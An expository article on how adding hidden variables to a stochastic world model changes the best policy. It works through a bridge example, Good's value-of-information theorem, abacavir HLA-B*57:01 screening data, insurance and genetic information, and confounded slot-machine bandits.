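# When refining a stochastic world model changes which actions look catastrophic

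## How a better model can turn noise into something predictable

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a world model is an agent's description of how the world responds to its actions. A doctor's estimate of how often a drug harms patients is a world model, and so is the simulator inside a robot. Most world models are stochastic, meaning that they give probabilities for different outcomes instead of predicting a single one. Some of that chance may be a permanent feature of the world, but much of it stands in for causes that nobody has measured yet, which a more detailed model can include. An action that carried a small average risk under the old model may then prove safe in most cases and disastrous in a few. The best choice can change as a result, even though the old probabilities were correct as averages.

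*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It argues that a useful one must cover how the environment changes under intervention and which hidden variables matter for control. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to calculate with. There, a world model is any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

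A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes given what it has observed. A policy's expected utility under a given model is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The optimal policy under that model is the one with the highest expected utility. A new model can therefore make a different policy optimal even if the agent's values stay the same. It can also change which actions count as catastrophic, which here means that their expected loss under a given model is very large or cannot be undone.

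A world model is most likely to be poor at predicting rare outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned a world model, and that an observer can extract it from the agent's policy. But their guarantee is weak for small probabilities. If a transition happens 1 percent of the time, and an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, their error bound is about 1.5 percentage points. That bound allows the agent's model to put the chance at zero.

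### Adding the hidden variable

A hidden variable is a quantity that influences the outcome but is missing from the coarser model. Call it h. A refinement is a more detailed model that adds h and gives back the old probabilities when averaged over it:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ P(h | s) · P(s′ | s, a, h)

The left side is the coarse model. The right side averages the predictions for each value of h, weighted by how common that value is in state s. The weight P(h | s) omits the action a, which amounts to assuming that h does not vary with what the agent chooses. This assumption is often false, and the last part of this section drops it.

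*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson gave in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only one in five marked cards is a court card, so the probability falls to 1/5. Each figure is correct relative to a description of the card, and Hosiasson asked why anyone should prefer the figure based on the fuller description.

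In principle, a refinement always exists. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite any Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. At each step, the environment draws a next state for every pair of state and action and records the results in a table. The agent then acts, and the world moves to the state the table lists for that action. In the ordinary version, the agent can't see the table and knows only the probabilities. If it sees the table before acting, nothing about the next step is uncertain. Since this works for any stochastic model, being able to write chance as ignorance of h has no practical value by itself. The practical value depends on how h behaves and who can find it out.

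### One bridge and several kinds of chance

A traveller gains 4 units of utility by crossing a bridge. The bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, which would lose the traveller 500 units and end the crossings for good. Staying at home is worth 0.

Suppose the cause is a flood surge that comes at random, one day in a hundred, and the traveller cannot see it coming. A crossing is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 500 = −1.04 on average, so the optimal policy is never to cross. The decision is fairly close, since the traveller would break even at a collapse probability of 4/504, or about 0.79 percent. Someone who crossed daily anyway would have a 63 percent chance of a collapse within 100 days and an expected loss of about 66.

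If a gauge upstream shows the surge before the traveller sets out, the traveller crosses on the 99 percent of days without a surge and stays at home on the rest, which is worth 3.96 a day. The best policy changes from never crossing to nearly always crossing, even though the bridge is as dangerous as before and the traveller wants the same things. Crossing on a surge day also becomes catastrophic in the sense defined above, with an expected loss of 500, whereas the coarse model gave an expected loss of 1.04 for crossing on any day.

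If a safe crossing gained 10, the coarse model would value crossing at 4.90 and the traveller would cross every day. The gauge would then have the opposite effect, giving the traveller a reason not to cross on one day in a hundred.

*Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (Merlis, 2024) gives a similar example. An agent must move along a chain of states to reach a reward. At each link, it can wait or take another action, which moves it forward with probability 1/A, where A is the number of actions, and otherwise drops it into a dead end. With ten actions and twenty links, an agent that cannot see ahead reaches the reward with probability 1 in 10²⁰. An agent that sees where each action would lead waits until one would move it forward, so its probability of reaching the reward does not shrink as the chain grows.

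Now suppose the danger to the bridge is a crack in a pier instead of a surge. One bridge in a hundred has such a crack and falls at the first crossing, and the others stand forever. Nobody can see the crack, so the first crossing alone is still worth −1.04. But a traveller who gets across learns that the bridge is sound, and each later day's crossing is worth a certain 4. A plan to cross for two days is therefore worth 2.92, and a plan for 100 days is worth 0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 500 = 391. The coarse model's 1 percent risk is correct for an untried bridge but too high for one that has already held. Anyone who applied that risk anew each day would never cross and would forgo the expected gain of 391.

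The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting. It differs greatly between the two bridges, although the risk on the first morning is the same.

| Cause of collapse | Seen beforehand? | Best policy | Value over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, new each day | No | Never cross | 0 |
| Surge, new each day | Yes | Cross on clear days | 396 |
| Crack, permanent | No | Cross daily | 391 |
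| Crack, permanent | Yes | Cross daily if sound | 396 |

A gauge for the surge is worth 396, and a survey of the pier is worth 5. The survey is worth less because a pier's fault is permanent, so the traveller can find out most of what matters by crossing once, with a 1 percent chance of disaster.

Finally, suppose 1,000 travellers set out at the same moment over 1,000 bridges. The expected number of collapses is 10. If the causes of collapse are independent, the actual number will nearly always lie between about 4 and 16. If all the bridges contain steel from one batch, and the batch is either good or bad, there is a 99 percent chance that none falls and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fall together. If losses simply add up, the expected utility is −1,040 in both cases. The expected utilities differ if losing every bridge at once is worse than a thousand separate losses, for example because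 the region has no other roads.

A common cause also makes a trial worthwhile. One traveller can go first while 999 wait, and if the bridge holds, the rest can follow safely. That plan has an expected value of 3,955. If the faults were independent, the trial would give the others no information.

Statisticians call the two kinds of uncertainty in these examples aleatoric and epistemic. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that counts as irreducible within the chosen model, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. They stress that the border often depends on the model. A die roll is aleatoric for someone who does not track the die's motion, but tracking it would make the roll predictable in principle. Likewise, the traveller's 1 percent is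 aleatoric until the model includes the surge, when it becomes epistemic. They see a limit in standard quantum mechanics, where no richer model makes the moment of a radioactive decay predictable.

### Good's theorem

The gauge helped the traveller, and there is a general condition under which an observation can't be expected to do harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued in a three-page note that if making an observation doesn't itself lower utility, then observing first and choosing afterwards has an expected utility at least as high as choosing at once. Torsell shows that Hosiasson had a version of the argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a manuscript published decades after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

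Write P(e) for the probability of making observation e, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of action a once e is in. The two values to compare are:

Choosing at once: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a | e)

Observing first: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a | e)

For every e, the best action given e does at least as well as any fixed action. This also holds on average over e, so observing e before acting is worth at least as much as committing to any fixed action, including the one that looked best beforehand.

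The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. With the gauge, the best choices for the bridge are worth 4 on a clear day and 0 on a surge day, which average to 3.96. Without the gauge, the averages are −1.04 for crossing and 0 for staying, and the larger of those is 0. (A planner that also maximised over the weather would arrive at 4. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, find this sort of shortcut adequate only where there is little randomness.) Merlis explains the inequality in step-by-step problems by noting that an agent that sees ahead can ignore what it sees, so every policy it had before is still available.

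According to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, the gain is positive whenever there is some chance that the information will change the decision. Suppose the gauge never gives a false alarm but misses some surges. If it catches half of them, a silent gauge lowers the collapse probability to about 0.5 percent, so the traveller crosses, and the gauge is worth 1.46 a day. If it catches only one in five, a silent gauge still leaves the probability just above the break-even point, so the traveller stays at home whatever the reading and the gauge is worth nothing.

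The mathematician David Blackwell extended the comparison from "some information or none" to any two sources of information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is attainable with the first. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, this holds exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by adding random noise. The gauge that misses half the surges is a garbling of the perfect one, because someone could reproduce it by tossing a coin at each surge and suppressing the perfect gauge's alarm on tails. So everyone does at least as well with the perfect gauge, whatever their utilities. The 1951 paper proved the full equivalence only for two possible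 states of the world, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, covered experiments with infinitely many outcomes as well.

Many pairs of sources have no such ranking, so which imperfect refinement is better depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. For example, a second gauge might catch every surge but also sound on a tenth of clear days. The traveller prefers this gauge, which is worth 3.56 a day, to the half-blind one. A rescue service that launches its boats only when a surge is certain would prefer the half-blind gauge, because only 9 percent of the second gauge's alarms are correct.

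### What the theorem assumes

The refined model has to be right. Good's inequality is about expectations calculated with the agent's own probabilities. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) explains that it requires what the agent learns to be true, exactly one of the possible observations to be true in each possible world, and the agent to update by the usual rule of conditional probability.

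Even then, a true observation can mislead in a single case. In his example, an agent gives equal credence to sun, wind and rain. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14, 6 or 1 respectively, so the agent would stay in. If truthfully told that it is not raining, the agent goes out, and on a windy day gets 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that such losses are outweighed on average, and even that guarantee fails if the model is wrong. A traveller who trusts a disconnected gauge stuck on "clear" crosses every day, gets −1.04 per crossing, and would be better off with no gauge.

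The utilities must stay the same too. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the reader rationally declines it.

The agent must also be able to revise its policy. A traveller ordered never to cross gets 0 with or without the gauge. Skyrms adds that the agent must expect to use the information properly. In his counterexample, a captor is about to implant a worm in a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

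Good's theorem also requires that neither other people nor the world react to the looking. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which another agent reacts. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the chooser to glance out of the window before choosing. If she expected the glance, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing; if not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The chooser thinks the two equally likely, so without looking he takes the white box and expects $1. Glancing would be evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so he would switch to the black box, whose expected payoff before he looks is only 50 cents. He therefore does better not to look, even though looking is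 free.

These examples are situations that the two formulas fail to describe, so they do not refute Good's inequality, which is plain arithmetic. Information is also not entirely free even when the observation is, because using it takes computation. Pla and colleagues prove that exact planning is NP-hard, and so very probably infeasible for large problems, once an agent sees two or more steps ahead. It stays tractable for one step. They also give an efficient method that comes as close to the optimum as the user likes for any fixed depth, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the exact optimum.

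### When a refinement changes the decision

If a hidden variable h is drawn independently in each case and nobody observes it, the agent's policy cannot depend on h. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so averaging over h first or last gives the same number, and every available policy has exactly the value it had under the coarse model. The refined model may be better science, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. For example, learning that surges cause the collapses doesn't help a traveller who has no gauge to detect a surge.

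This equality fails if h can be observed, because the policy can then differ from one value of h to another. It also fails if h persists, because one outcome then carries information about the next, or if many cases share a cause, because that changes the odds of them all failing at once. Two further conditions apply more to people than to bridges.

The hidden variable may be a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of action and its outcome. Suppose the bridge falls only under heavy carts, and drivers of heavy carts nearly always take the ford instead. The bridge collapses in 1 percent of recorded crossings because 1 percent of the carts that crossed were heavy. The term P(h | s) in the refinement formula has to become P(h | s, a), since the mix of carts on the bridge differs from the mix overall. The 1 percent rate is accurate for drivers who chose their own route, but it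 doesn't estimate what would happen if everyone crossed. If half of all carts are heavy and the authorities close the ford, the bridge will collapse in half of the attempted crossings.

Suppose instead that a toll keeper can read the gauge, and so knows h, but the traveller can't. The keeper wants the bridge to collapse and offers a bonus of 2 for a safe crossing, but only on surge days. Under the coarse model, the crossing is now worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 500 = 0.94, so the traveller should accept. The chance of collapse is 1 percent averaged over all days, but 100 percent on the days when the keeper makes the offer.

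## Abacavir: a drug reaction that looked random until a gene explained it

The bridge example is invented, but HIV medicine has a real case with good data. Abacavir stops HIV from copying itself, and doctors prescribe it with other antiretroviral drugs. Most patients tolerate it. *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports that 5 to 8 percent had a hypersensitivity reaction in the first six weeks, with symptoms such as fever, rash, nausea and exhaustion. The symptoms grew worse with each dose and faded quickly once the patient stopped. Restarting the drug was more dangerous, and *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases* lists life-threatening falls in blood pressure and death among the possible results.

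Doctors could not tell beforehand who would react, so they prescribed abacavir, watched for symptoms and stopped it for good if a reaction seemed likely. Under this coarse model, the first dose was an acceptable risk, but restarting the drug after a reaction already counted as catastrophic.

### The gene and the mechanism

Only a handful of patients reacted, and the risk differed by race, which suggested a genetic cause, according to *Understanding the Economic Value of Molecular Diagnostic Tests*. In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B\*57:01. *A Comprehensive Review of HLA and Severe Cutaneous Adverse Drug Reactions* credits the first report to Mallal's group, which studied patients in Western Australia. The drug's manufacturer also found the link by going back through its trial data.

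HLA genes carry the instructions for proteins that display peptides, short fragments of other proteins, on the surface of cells. T cells, a type of immune cell, inspect these peptides and normally ignore the body's own. *Unconventional modes of peptide–HLA-I presentation change the rules of TCR engagement* explains that abacavir binds in the groove that holds the peptides, mainly in a pocket that usually takes a peptide's tail end. This changes the pocket's shape and chemistry, so a different set of the patient's own peptides fits. Up to a quarter of the peptides on display are then new, according to a conference summary in *Abstracts from the 8th Drug Hypersensitivity Meeting (DHM)* (2018). T cells respond to the new peptides as if they were foreign.

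The fit is so specific that closely related variants do not cause the reaction, even those that differ from HLA-B\*57:01 by only two amino acids. *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity* reports that T cells no longer responded when researchers changed a single amino acid in the protein. This helps rule out ancestry as a confounder. The risk differed by race, so the variant might have been only a marker of ancestry, with the real cause elsewhere.

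### The PREDICT-1 trial

Mallal and colleagues tested whether screening would prevent reactions in a trial called PREDICT-1. They enrolled 1,956 patients with HIV in 19 countries who needed treatment that included abacavir and had never taken the drug. They randomly assigned 980 patients to a genetic test before treatment and withheld abacavir from the 55 carriers they found. The 976 patients in the control group were due to get abacavir without a test, and the researchers analysed their blood samples only at the end. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was in which group, so test results could not influence how doctors judged a rash.

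Fever and rash have many causes, so the researchers also used a skin patch test. Six to ten weeks after a suspected reaction, they applied abacavir to the patient's skin and looked for a local immune response. They counted a reaction as confirmed if the patch test supported the doctor's diagnosis. The patch test cannot replace the genetic test, because it works only in people who have already taken the drug.

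Confirmed reactions occurred in 23 of 842 control patients (2.7 percent) and in none of 802 screened patients. Doctors diagnosed a reaction in 66 of 847 control patients (7.8 percent) and 27 of 803 screened patients (3.4 percent). Those 27 diagnoses were probably mistakes. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had reported the reaction in 2 to 7 percent of patients who were not taking abacavir.

The control group shows how the risk divides, since carriers there received the drug too.

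| Control group | Share of patients | Confirmed reaction | Doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 100% | 2.7% (23 of 842) | 7.8% (66 of 847) |
| Carrier | about 6% | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 61.2% (30 of 49) |
| Non-carrier | about 94% | 0% (0 of 794) | 4.5% (36 of 798) |

Of the people who tested positive, 47.9 percent had a confirmed reaction, which is the test's positive predictive value. None of those who tested negative did, so its negative predictive value was 100 percent. The true risk for non-carriers may not be exactly zero, but the upper limit of its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.5 percent. For reactions diagnosed by doctors, the two values were 61.2 and 95.5 percent.

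As in any refinement, the new probabilities average to the old one: 0.057 × 0.479 + 0.943 × 0 = 0.027. A carrier's risk was more than 17 times that average.

Some of the apparent randomness came from mistaken diagnoses rather than from the drug. The gene variant accounts for only 30 of the 66 reactions that doctors diagnosed, but for all 23 that were confirmed. The mistaken diagnoses had led some earlier researchers to conclude that the test missed many cases, especially in populations where the variant is rare.

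GlaxoSmithKline paid for the trial and held the data, and Mallal was the sole shareholder of a company with a patent pending on the test. Blinding and randomisation limit how much these interests could have influenced the result. Another 121 patients took abacavir but could not be assessed, mostly because they stopped early for other reasons. Even if all of them had reacted, confirmed reactions would still have been significantly rarer with screening. About 85 percent of the patients assessed were white, but a US study cited in the paper also found the variant in every black patient with a confirmed reaction.

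### From "prescribe and watch" to "test, then prescribe"

The trial's figures show when the best policy changes. Suppose a patient who tolerates abacavir gains 1 unit of utility compared with taking the next-best drug, and a confirmed reaction costs L units. The expected utility of prescribing it is then:

Average patient: (819 − 23L) / 842

Carrier: (25 − 23L) / 48

Non-carrier: 1

Without a test, prescribing is worthwhile if L is below about 36. For a known carrier, it is worthwhile only if L is below about 1.1. Between those values, the best policy is to prescribe to everyone if there is no test, and to everyone except carriers if there is one. If L is 10, for example, the first policy is worth 0.70 per patient and the second 0.94, so the test is worth using if it costs less than 0.24 per patient.

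If L were above 36, the test would change the policy in the opposite direction. Doctors without a test would have to withhold the drug from everyone, and the test would let them prescribe it to the 94 percent who can take it safely. If L were below 1.1, doctors would prescribe the drug whatever the result, so the test would have no value.

L depends on the patient's care, so the trial does not fix its value. All the reactions in PREDICT-1 cleared up without lasting harm, under close observation. L would be much higher in a clinic where a patient might stop the drug, recover and start again without anyone recognising the reaction. The old policy was like crossing the bridge once to find out whether the pier was cracked, but it was reasonable because a doctor who notices a reaction early can usually stop it.

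### Carriers who do not react

The refined model is still stochastic. In the control group, 25 of 48 carriers had no confirmed reaction, and 19 of 49 showed no sign of a reaction during six weeks on the drug. Mallal and colleagues estimate that screening 100 people prevents about four diagnoses of hypersensitivity and denies the drug to two carriers who would have tolerated it.

There may be another hidden variable. *Pathogenesis and diagnosis of delayed-type drug hypersensitivity reactions* reports that T cells that respond to abacavir have been found in healthy carriers who had never taken it, so having such cells does not explain who falls ill. *Keystone Epitope Theory* reports that in mice another group of T cells actively maintains tolerance to the drug. It proposes that a reaction occurs only when the altered peptides resemble those of a virus for which the patient has immune memory.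 If so, a record of past infections might eventually show which carriers can take abacavir safely. Until then, the 48 percent is aleatoric uncertainty relative to a model that includes the gene but no further causes.

### What prescribers must do now

The US label requires doctors to screen every patient before starting abacavir unless they already know the result. According to DrugCentral, carriers and anyone who has reacted to the drug before must not take it. The label text in the University of Washington's *Boxed Warning* gives suspected reaction rates of 8 percent in nine trials without screening and 1 percent in trials that excluded carriers. Under the label, doctors should still diagnose a reaction from symptoms, whatever the test showed. Guidance from the UK Clinical Pharmacy Association likewise states that carriers should never start the drug.

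The US government's *Guidelines for the Use of Antiretroviral Agents* say that doctors should record a positive result as an allergy, but that it is still reasonable to start abacavir with counselling and monitoring where screening is not readily available. Doctors who know that the gene matters but cannot observe it can therefore still follow the old policy.

Highleyman, a journalist who covers HIV treatment, reports that US guidelines removed abacavir from the list of first treatments recommended for most people, partly because it requires a test and partly because of a link to heart disease.

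### When a public forecast does harm

Good's theorem applies to the abacavir test, but not to news that changes what other people are willing to agree to. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that such news can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have wealth of 100. Exactly one of them carries a gene variant that will cause an illness costing 64, and nobody knows which one. Both dislike risk, and each person's utility is the square root of their wealth.

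If they agree to split the cost, each ends up with 68 for certain, which has a utility of √68, or about 8.25. Suppose instead that a laboratory announces the carrier's name before they sign. The non-carrier then has no reason to share and keeps 100, while the carrier is left with 36. Before the announcement, each therefore has an expected utility of (√100 + √36)/2 = 8, the same as the utility of a guaranteed 64. Each would pay up to 4 to delay the announcement until they had signed.

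Their combined wealth is 136 in both cases. The announcement harms them only by preventing the agreement. It would not matter to them if they were indifferent to risk, and it would do no harm if they had already signed.

Hirshleifer's argument was about trade in claims to corn under different future conditions, not medical insurance. He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an outsider not to reveal which condition was coming before they could trade, though he added that this may change if people can use the news to produce more. Ada and Ben are likewise both better off with the announcement, even without insurance, if knowing the carrier's name allows early treatment that cuts the cost of the illness from 64 to below about 58. They do better still by signing first and testing afterwards.

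This is why the abacavir test raises little of the problem. *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom* notes that drug-response tests are predictive only when a particular drug is prescribed. A carrier can take another drug, so the result is very useful to a doctor but of little interest to an insurer. The reverse is true of a test for a serious disease that nobody can prevent.

### How large the effect is

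The nearest estimate of Hirshleifer's loss concerns health in general rather than genes. In *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) simulated a health insurance market and compared the losses from reclassification risk and adverse selection. Reclassification risk is the risk that news about a person's health will raise their premium. Adverse selection arises when people know more about their own risk than insurers are allowed to use, so those at high risk buy more cover and push up the price for everyone else. The loss from reclassification risk when insurers could price some health information was five times the loss from adverse selection when they could not.

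Many countries ban or restrict insurers' use of genetic results. A ban protects people from higher premiums after a bad result, but they can still use the result themselves when deciding what insurance to buy. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, found that carriers of the mutation for Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder, were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

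The effect on a whole market can still be small when mutations are rare. Hoy and Witt (2007), in *Welfare Effects of Banning Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*, simulated a ban on insurers' use of test results for two breast cancer genes and found generally modest costs.

Newer tests add up the small effects of a million or more variants, so they are informative about everyone's risk. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, used data on nearly 500,000 people in Britain to study insurance that pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a serious illness. Even under their cautious assumption about accuracy, they expect future tests to show that men whom an insurer would charge the same price have risks of prostate cancer by age 65 ranging from 0.4 percent at the 5th percentile to 16.5 percent at the 95th.

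They also modeled a market for heart disease cover in which 30 percent of people initially buy insurance. If everyone knew their current genetic score, that share would fall to 21.4 percent, and with the expected future scores the market would disappear. But when only one person in ten is tested, the researchers find little adverse selection, however accurate the test is.

The economist Alex Tabarrok observes in Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Prediction and Adverse Selection* (2025) that insurance markets have not broken down since the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. In 1994 he proposed a remedy in case they did, which was to insure people against the test result itself. Ada and Ben could agree before the test that whoever gets the good news will pay the other 32, leaving each with 68. The remedy works only if people buy the cover before they learn the result, and an insurer would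 need to know that they had not already taken the test privately.

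## The greedy casino: payouts tied to the gambler's own inclination

Doctors needed a laboratory test to find the gene behind abacavir reactions. Sometimes an agent already has evidence about a hidden variable, because the variable also influences what the agent is inclined to do. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) invented a casino in which a gambler who uses this evidence wins three times as often as one who acts on impulse.

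The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. In the fuller version of the story that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) tell in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, one machine of the pair blinks and the other does not. Sober gamblers prefer the quiet machine and drunk gamblers the blinking one, though none of them realise that drink or lights affect their choice. Half the gamblers are drunk, each machine is equally likely to be the one that blinks, and the two facts are independent. Sensors in the machines detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino sets the chance of winning to match:

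| | Sober, M2 blinks | Sober, M1 blinks | Drunk, M2 blinks | Drunk, M1 blinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning on M1 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of winning on M2 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Gambler leans towards | M1 | M2 | M2 | M1 |

In every column, the gambler leans towards the worse machine.

### Three win rates

Each column covers a quarter of all visits. Gamblers who lean towards M1 are either sober with M2 blinking or drunk with M1 blinking. If they follow their inclination, they win (10 + 20)/2 = 15 percent of the time. The same is true of gamblers who lean towards M2.

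A gambler who chooses by coin flip plays each machine equally often in all four columns. The win rate on M1 is then (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30 percent, and on M2 it is (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30 percent.

Gamblers who lean towards M1 but play M2 win (50 + 40)/2 = 45 percent of the time, and so do those who lean towards M2 but play M1.

The law in the story requires slot machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time. State inspectors recruit players from the casino floor and pay them to play a machine picked at random. In this test, both machines pay out exactly 30 percent of the time, so the casino passes, although its ordinary customers win half as often. The two machines look identical because M1 is better for half the players and M2 for the other half, and random assignment averages over both groups.

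Adding the gambler's inclination refines the inspectors' model in the same sense as for the bridge, since 15 and 45 percent average to 30. This refinement can also reverse the best policy. Suppose a play costs 35 cents and a win pays $1. On the inspectors' figures, each play loses 5 cents on average, so the best policy is to stay away. But gamblers who act against their inclination gain an average of 10 cents per play, so they should play every time. If a play costs 20 cents, playing is profitable on the inspectors' figures, but a gambler who plays on impulse loses an average of 5 cents per play.

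### Seeing and doing

Drink and lights are confounders, like the weight of the carts at the bridge. To deal with confounders, statisticians distinguish two probabilities. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who chose x for themselves. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone outside the usual process sets the choice to x. The do-operator removes whatever normally determines x and leaves the rest of the system as it was. If h stands for the hidden variables, the two are:

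P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

P(y | do(x)) = Σₕ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

The first formula weights each column of the payout table by how common it is among people who chose that machine, and the second by how common it is among all gamblers. In the casino, the first gives 15 percent and the second gives 30 percent. Without a confounder, P(h | x) equals P(h), so both formulas give the same result.

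The usual lesson is that experiments are a better guide to choosing actions than observation. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where doctors prescribe treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. If the youngest 40 percent of patients would recover on A and the youngest 30 percent on B, the clinic's records will show no recoveries on A, because only the oldest patients got it, and a 37.5 percent recovery rate on B. A randomised trial would find 40 percent on A and 30 percent on B, which is the correct ranking and the reverse of the one in the records.

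The casino example shows that even a perfect randomised trial can miss the best policy. The trial compares the machines' average payouts, which are equal, and discards the information about which machine each recruit would have chosen.

### Why standard bandit algorithms fail

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, so it has to balance trying each option against using the one that looks best so far. In Thompson sampling, for example, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each machine's win rate, draws one value from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw.

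Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran Thompson sampling and three other standard algorithms in the casino. None picked the better machine more often than a coin flip would. The algorithms ignore the gambler's inclination when they choose, so their estimates settle at P(y | do(x)), which is 30 percent for both machines no matter how much more data they collect.

Researchers score bandit algorithms by regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. The best choice in the casino wins 45 percent of the time and a standard algorithm wins 30 percent, so the algorithm loses 0.15 wins per play, or about 150 over 1,000 plays. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that Thompson sampling's regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, because it cannot use the information in the player's natural choice.

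### The regret decision criterion

The remedy that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose is to interrupt the gambler just before the play and treat the intended choice as evidence. A standard algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E(Y | do(a)), the average reward when someone sets the action to a. Their regret decision criterion chooses the action with the highest value of:

E(Yₐ | X = x)

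Here x is the machine the gambler is about to play, a is the one they end up playing, and Yₐ is the result of playing a. When a differs from x, the quantity is counterfactual, because it concerns how people who were about to play one machine would have done on the other. A counterfactual policy is a rule that turns intended actions into executed ones. In the casino, the best such policy is to always switch machines.

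The gambler can discover this without seeing the payout table or knowing that drink and lights matter. By watching other customers, the gambler can see that following an inclination wins 15 percent of the time. The inspectors' trial shows that M2 wins 30 percent of the time when players don't choose their machine. Half of those players were inclined towards M2 and won 15 percent of the time. If q is the win rate of the other half, who were inclined towards M1, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q is 0.45.

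With three or more machines there are too many unknowns for this calculation. The learner must then record each intended choice, pick a machine at random and compare results among people with the same intention.

In this example, knowing the gambler's inclination is as good as knowing both the lights and whether the gambler is drunk. An agent who knew both would pick the 50 percent machine for sober gamblers and the 40 percent machine for drunk ones, which also averages 45 percent. The advice assumes that the payouts stay fixed. A casino that noticed the switching could swap them, and the gambler would then face an opponent who predicts their choices.

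A confounder doesn't guarantee that knowing the intention is useful. In Park and Lee's clinic, the patients doctors intend to treat with A will not recover on either treatment, and the rest do better on A. Giving everyone A is therefore optimal, whatever the doctor intended. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, Skalnes (2022) proves that observing an intention has no value if it carries no information about the reward once the action is fixed. The clinic shows that its value can be zero even when it does carry such information.

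### The simulations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three versions of Thompson sampling over 1,000 plays, averaging the results of 1,000 runs. The first ignored the gambler's inclination. The second treated it as an ordinary observation and learned from scratch how each machine paid for each inclination. The third, causal Thompson sampling, also used the inclination, but it started with the win rates of gamblers who follow theirs and gave extra weight early on to whichever machine looked better.

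They repeated the test in a second casino, where watching customers and running a randomised trial lead to opposite conclusions about which machine is better. Customers who choose M1 win 40 percent of the time, and those who choose M2 win 15 percent. In the trial, M1 wins 35 percent of the time and M2 wins 37.5 percent. The best policy is again to switch machines, which wins 60 percent of the time for people who lean towards M1 and 30 percent for those who lean towards M2.

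| Learner | Average regret, greedy casino | Average regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats it as an observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the greedy casino, recording the inclination alone achieves about 93 percent of the total reduction in regret. The rest comes from the head start gained by watching other gamblers, which matters most early on, while the learner is still finding out whether to switch.

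### Can a program's intentions hide anything?

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, object that an agent learning from its own actions has little use for the criterion. They reason that people are often unaware of what influences their choices, but a program's interface defines what can influence its choices, and its designers can list those inputs. The causes of the program's choices are therefore unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program.

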